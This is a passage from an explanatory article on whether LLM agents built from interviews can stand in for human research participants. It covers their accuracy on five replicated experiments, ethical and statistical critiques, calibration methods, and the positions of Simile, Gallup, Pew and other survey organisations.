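| Experiment and the effect it tests | People, April 2026 | Interview-based agents, April 2026 | People, November 2026 | Interview-based agents, November 2026 |
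| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ames and Fiske: people focus more on blame when a harm was deliberate | 8.03 | 12.59 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Cooney and colleagues: people expect to mind losing a bonus less if a coin flip decided it | 0.40 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 2.84 |
| Halevy and Halali: people who recall stepping into friends' conflict rate doing so as more beneficial | 0.93 | 2.98 | 0.90 | 4.70 |
| Rai and colleagues: people are readier to harm a dehumanised stranger for money | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
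| Schilke and colleagues: people with more power trust others less | 0.36 | 2.97 | 0.33 | 1.73 |

In the April figures, the agents' effects correlated with people's at 0.98 across five studies. One of those studies has a human effect of 8.03, about nine times the next largest, and without it the correlation is about 0.76. In the November revision, the human effect in that study is 0.41. The participants are the same, so the change presumably comes from how the team calculated the effect. The correlation across all five studies is now 0.91, but with so few studies the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.99.

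Larooij and Törnberg's worry about published findings applies here, since all five studies appeared between 2015 and 2017 and the model may have learned their results. The Rai experiment is a small piece of evidence against that explanation. The original study reported an effect, but neither Park's participants nor the interview-based agents showed one, although the demographic agents did.

The agents were much worse at predicting the size of effects. In April, they exaggerated all five, including the effect of power on trust, which was 0.36 in people and 2.97 in agents. In November, their effects were typically about five times too large. In the power scenario, all 513 demographic agents in one condition chose the same option, and only 1 of 539 chose it in the other. These errors would matter to anyone using agents to plan a study, because larger effects need fewer participants to detect.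 Leaving aside the Rai experiment, where people showed almost no effect, a researcher relying on the interview-based agents would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition for studies that need 21 to 145.

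## Should simulated participants replace real ones?

Better models may reduce the errors described so far. Some critics would still object to replacing people with agents, because people would lose their say in the research even if the agents predicted their answers accurately. Another objection is that an agent that matched people in past studies may give misleading results in the next one, and researchers can't detect this without asking people.

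### What people lose when a model answers for them

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals to use AI in place of human participants, consisting of 13 papers and reports and three commercial products. They judged ten to favour substitution, five to be mixed, including Park's 2022 paper on the simulated forum SimReddit, and one to be critical. The reviewers left out Smallville because Park's team was studying the characters themselves, not using them in place of research participants.

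Fourteen of the proposals were meant to make research faster or larger, eight to cut costs, eight to add demographic diversity, and six to protect participants from harm. The arguments for SimReddit were speed and protection. Another proposal gave the example of testing what to say to a suicidal person, an experiment that would be unethical to run on people.

Agnew and colleagues take these aims seriously and accept that technical progress may remove some of the obstacles. One such obstacle is that a model's training data ends at a fixed date, so a model trained before 2018 wouldn't have predicted how that year's Facebook data scandal changed people's worries about privacy. But they argue that replacing participants with models conflicts with three values, however good the models become.

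Representation, as they use the word, means bringing people's needs and views into a project and responding when those views change. Inclusion means giving people some power over the project. Human participants can withhold data, drop out, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator or a newspaper. A developer who uses a model instead takes over some of those powers, and others disappear. Several proposals suggested simulating groups that researchers have long excluded or exploited, so those groups would appear in the data but still have no say in the project.

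The third value is understanding. Researchers interpret what people do partly by imagining themselves in the same position. Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory, nudges the computer mouse and registers a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher has no reason to think the alien preferred anything. A language model is less foreign because it learned from human writing, but Agnew and colleagues think the possibility of "trading places" with one is still very limited.

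For *Simulacrum of Stories* (2025), Shivani Kapania, Agnew and colleagues had 19 qualitative researchers try interviewing a language model. The researchers found its stories more familiar than they had expected, but after several exchanges they found the answers short on depth and context. They also objected that the method removes participants' consent and agency. Messeri and Crockett, whom Park cited in 2024, worry that if simulated participants make some questions very cheap to study, researchers across science may drift towards those questions and come to believe they understand more about people than they do.

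The argument about power is most convincing where participants have some power to lose, such as when a company consults users about a design or a government consults residents about a policy. An anonymous person ticking boxes in a survey has little influence over the research and usually doesn't meet the researcher. The argument about understanding also matters less when the aim is only to predict how many people will choose an option. SimReddit simulated forums that had no members yet, so the designer's alternative was often guesswork, although a designer could have asked likely members.

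Agnew and colleagues suggest that researchers could ask communities whether they want to give up their role as participants, involve them in setting the agenda, and let them monitor the models that stand in for them. Park's interview-based work does a small part of this, because each agent draws on an interview with someone who agreed to be simulated.

### What the 1,052 participants agreed to

Park and colleagues worked on the consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months. They told participants that they would build models to simulate how each person might behave or answer, and that other researchers might get access to the agents and data only for academic purposes. The team replaced names with pseudonyms, but warned that two hours of personal history are hard to anonymise and that future models might infer more from them. Participants can withdraw at any time,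 and for 25 years the team has promised to honour requests to remove data as far as it can. The team paid participants $60 for the interview and first round of tests and $30 for the second round, plus a bonus of up to $10 each time.

The code and overall results are public. Academic researchers can apply for the participants' de-identified questionnaire answers and the agents' answers to the same questions. The team has not released the interviews or the agents built from them, and it has ruled out any commercial use of either.

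These terms give participants far more control than people have over the online posts that models learn from. But the participants consented to simulation in general, not to each question their agent might be asked. In the interview, they could refuse a question, and the AI interviewer had instructions not to press anyone who refused for privacy reasons. The agents have no option to refuse, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered every item for all 1,052 people. The interviews also date from the summer of 2024. Participants whose views have since changed can withdraw, but the published terms describe no way to correct their agents. Agnew and colleagues object to this kind of unresponsiveness.

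### Why a good record isn't enough

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) sets out the objection about inference. Aaron Shaw of Northwestern University coauthored both this criticism and Park's study of 1,052 people.

They examine a common line of reasoning, which they call heuristic validation. A researcher shows that a model's answers resemble people's in some studies, and then relies on the model alone in a related one. They count the 2024 results from Park's team among the evidence that researchers offer for this. (They also credit the team with reporting where the human participants had failed to reproduce a published effect.)

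As Larooij and Törnberg also warned, a model may simply have learned an old study's result in training. The companies behind the largest models usually don't publish their training data, so researchers can rarely rule this out.

Even a model that has never seen the material can give misleading results if its errors are related to whatever the study compares. Suppose Democrats donate $12 on average and Republicans $10, and the model predicts $13 and $9. If the groups are the same size, the model gets the overall average of $11 right and is off by $1 for each group, but it doubles the difference between them from $2 to $4. High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which Naoki Egami and colleagues analysed predicted labels that were 90% accurate. The resulting estimate was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about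 40% of the time.

Park's agents make errors of this kind, since they produced differences between groups that the human data don't show. To show that a model's errors are harmless in a new study, a researcher would need to know how people respond in that study, and Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who already knew this wouldn't need the simulation.

They also cite a test of 156 published experiments in psychology and management, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But the models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not statistically significant in people. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would provide almost no evidence about whether people show the effect.

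### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses a smaller set of human answers to correct the simulated results. The researcher asks some people the question, has the model predict those same people's answers, and also has it predict answers for a larger group from the same population. One version of the method estimates an average like this:

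corrected average = people's average − λ × (model's average for those people − model's average for the larger group)

Suppose a researcher has a new question, scored from 0 to 100, and puts it to 200 of Park's 1,052 participants, chosen at random. Their average answer is 58. The agents of those 200 people average 66, and the agents of the other 852 average 70. With the weight λ set to 1:

58 − (66 − 70) = 62

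The agents overshoot by 8 points, but this cancels out because it affects both of their averages. If they overshot by 20 points, their averages would be 78 and 82, and the result would still be 62. The estimate rises from 58 to 62 because the agents of the 200 people scored 4 points lower than the rest, which suggests that the researcher happened to draw a slightly less favourable group. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions were worthless, λ would be close to 0 and the estimate would stay close to 58.

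With large enough samples, the corrected estimate is valid even if the model is biased, and it is at least as precise as an estimate from the human answers alone. This holds only if the people asked are drawn from the same population as the larger group and the model hasn't been trained on their answers. The guarantee applies over many estimates, so any single one can still miss the true value.

So far the gains have been small. David Broska, one of Hullman's coauthors, and his colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. A test on two large social surveys found gains of up to 14%.

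The arithmetic explains why. With an unlimited supply of simulated answers, the precision of an average is equivalent to this many people:

number of people asked ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation, across people, between the model's predictions and the real answers. A correlation of 0.35 adds only about 14%, so an agent that predicts differences between people poorly adds little, even if it estimates the average well. Park's interview-based agents might do better. Their correlation of 0.57 on ordered GSS questions would make the 200 people in the example as informative as about 270, given that there are only 852 other agents. This estimate is optimistic because the 0.57 describes the attitudes assumed to lie behind the answers rather than the answers themselves. The researcher would also first have to interview each of the 1,052 people for two hours. Park and colleagues accept that collecting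 such costly data makes sense mainly when researchers will use the agents for many purposes.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's bias would be just as happy using those answers alone. In many studies, the researcher probably would. Calibration is also impossible when nobody can collect human answers, as with experiments too dangerous to run or the attitudes of people in the past. Simulation is easiest to justify ethically for dangerous experiments, but researchers are least able to check its results there.

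### How Park and his coauthors have replied

In his papers, Park has not argued for replacing people with simulations. In the 2023 paper on Smallville, he and his colleagues wrote that agents should not replace human input in studies or design. They recommended agents for early prototypes, when participants are hard to gather, and for theories that would be difficult or risky to test on people.

*Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by the nine researchers who wrote the 2024 study, takes a similar position. It says current systems "must cover some distance before their use is reliable." It names over-reliance, privacy and damage to reputation as risks, and asks policymakers and researchers to work out suitable monitoring and consent.

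The fullest defence of the method is Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Michael Bernstein is one of the coauthors. They set out five challenges:

- Diversity: models give answers that are too alike. In a game where players choose a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for picking exactly one less than their opponent, models nearly always chose 19 or 20. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17.
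- Bias: models are systematically wrong about particular groups. Training a model to avoid stereotypes can make this worse. If half the chief executives in a simulation are women, it misrepresents the Fortune 500, where about 90% are men.
- Sycophancy: models are too eager to please. GPT-4 trusts other players more than people do, and more still if the prompt tells it to.
- Alienness: a model may give humanlike answers by a process quite unlike human thinking, so the resemblance can break down in the details.
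- Generalisation: a simulation that works on familiar surveys and populations may fail on new ones, which are what researchers most want to learn about.

Anthis and colleagues think researchers can solve all five problems, and they count Park's interviews among the promising approaches. For now, they recommend using simulations cautiously in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

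Hullman and colleagues see some value in this but expect less from it. Most hypotheses in exploratory research are wrong, and many of the real effects are small, so even a slight bias in the model could lead researchers to pursue effects that don't exist. In one set of simulated experiments, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it missed were among the smaller ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations to choose a study and how its participants then behaved. Over time, these reports would show how far to trust the models' rankings.

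Anthis and colleagues are cautious about how reliable simulations are at present. They define a simulation as producing data that researchers can use "as if it were" data from people, which makes it a substitute. They discuss whether anyone should build such simulations only briefly, in an appendix. Anthis was bolder in a 2025 article from Stanford, calling the models "remarkably similar to people" and suggesting a place for them in any part of social science research. Park and colleagues are more careful in the November 2026 revision, writing that their findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations." They present agents as a way to explore more questions and study designs before collecting more human data.

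### Simile, Gallup and the pollsters

Park, Bernstein and Percy Liang also have a commercial interest in simulation, as the founders of Simile. Robb Willer, another coauthor, owns equity in it, and Jonne Kamphorst, who joined for the revision, cofounded Prior Foundry, a competing business that simulates populations. The paper discloses all this. The team designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, and made the revisions afterwards. The study's funders included Google, Ford, American Express and the insurer AXA, which all have reason to want better predictions of customer behavior. Stanford holds the data, and the participants consented only to academic research, so Simile has to build its agents from interviews with other people.

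The interviews for the work with Gallup come from Gallup's own panel. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of the panel, which Gallup recruits by random sampling, have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Gallup is comparing the agents built from these interviews with real answers from the panel. It has promised not to use simulated responses for its published population estimates, replace direct measurement with them in its tracking research, or present them as human responses.

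Gallup sees a use for agents in testing draft questions, exploring new ideas and modelling hard-to-reach groups. Modelling hard-to-reach groups is the riskiest of these, because pollsters have few real answers from those groups to check the agents against. Marlar and Ritter describe the early results for the general population as close enough to justify more work, particularly on questions related to the interview topics, but they give no figures. Gallup also plans to measure how quickly the agents go out of date.

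Pew Research Center has rejected simulated respondents for its polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that surveys of "digital twins", agents modelled on particular people, estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Park's agents with both interviews and survey answers may not share the political part of this problem. On 92 questions related to ideology, they showed almost no overall lean towards either side.

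Pew Research Center would object even without such errors. Courtney Kennedy, who is in charge of its methods, explains in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* that polls give the public a voice and let leaders know what hardships people face. She accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but would still want pollsters to ask real people. Her argument is close to the one Agnew and colleagues make about representation. It is stronger for opinion polls than for most laboratory experiments, because politicians treat polls as the public's view and act on them.

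Other survey organisations have reached similar conclusions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested several popular methods for the polling company Verasight. One system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. This would be expected if models do best on questions whose answers are already widely published. Researchers at Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, ran a test closer to Park's. They surveyed 996 Americans, had an AI moderator interview them, and gave the transcripts to some of the simulated respondents. They concluded that simulation suits exploratory research but can't substitute for measurement, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. NORC, which runs the GSS,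 also defends human data in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*.

Verasight and Prolific make money from human respondents, and NORC runs its own survey panel, so they have as much reason to find fault with simulation as Simile's founders have to promote it. Pew is a nonprofit, but its reputation also depends on interviewing real people. Gallup sells surveys of real people and is developing new sets of agents with Simile, so it has interests on both sides. Gallup describes its validation as independent and has promised to publish the results, including the method's limitations.
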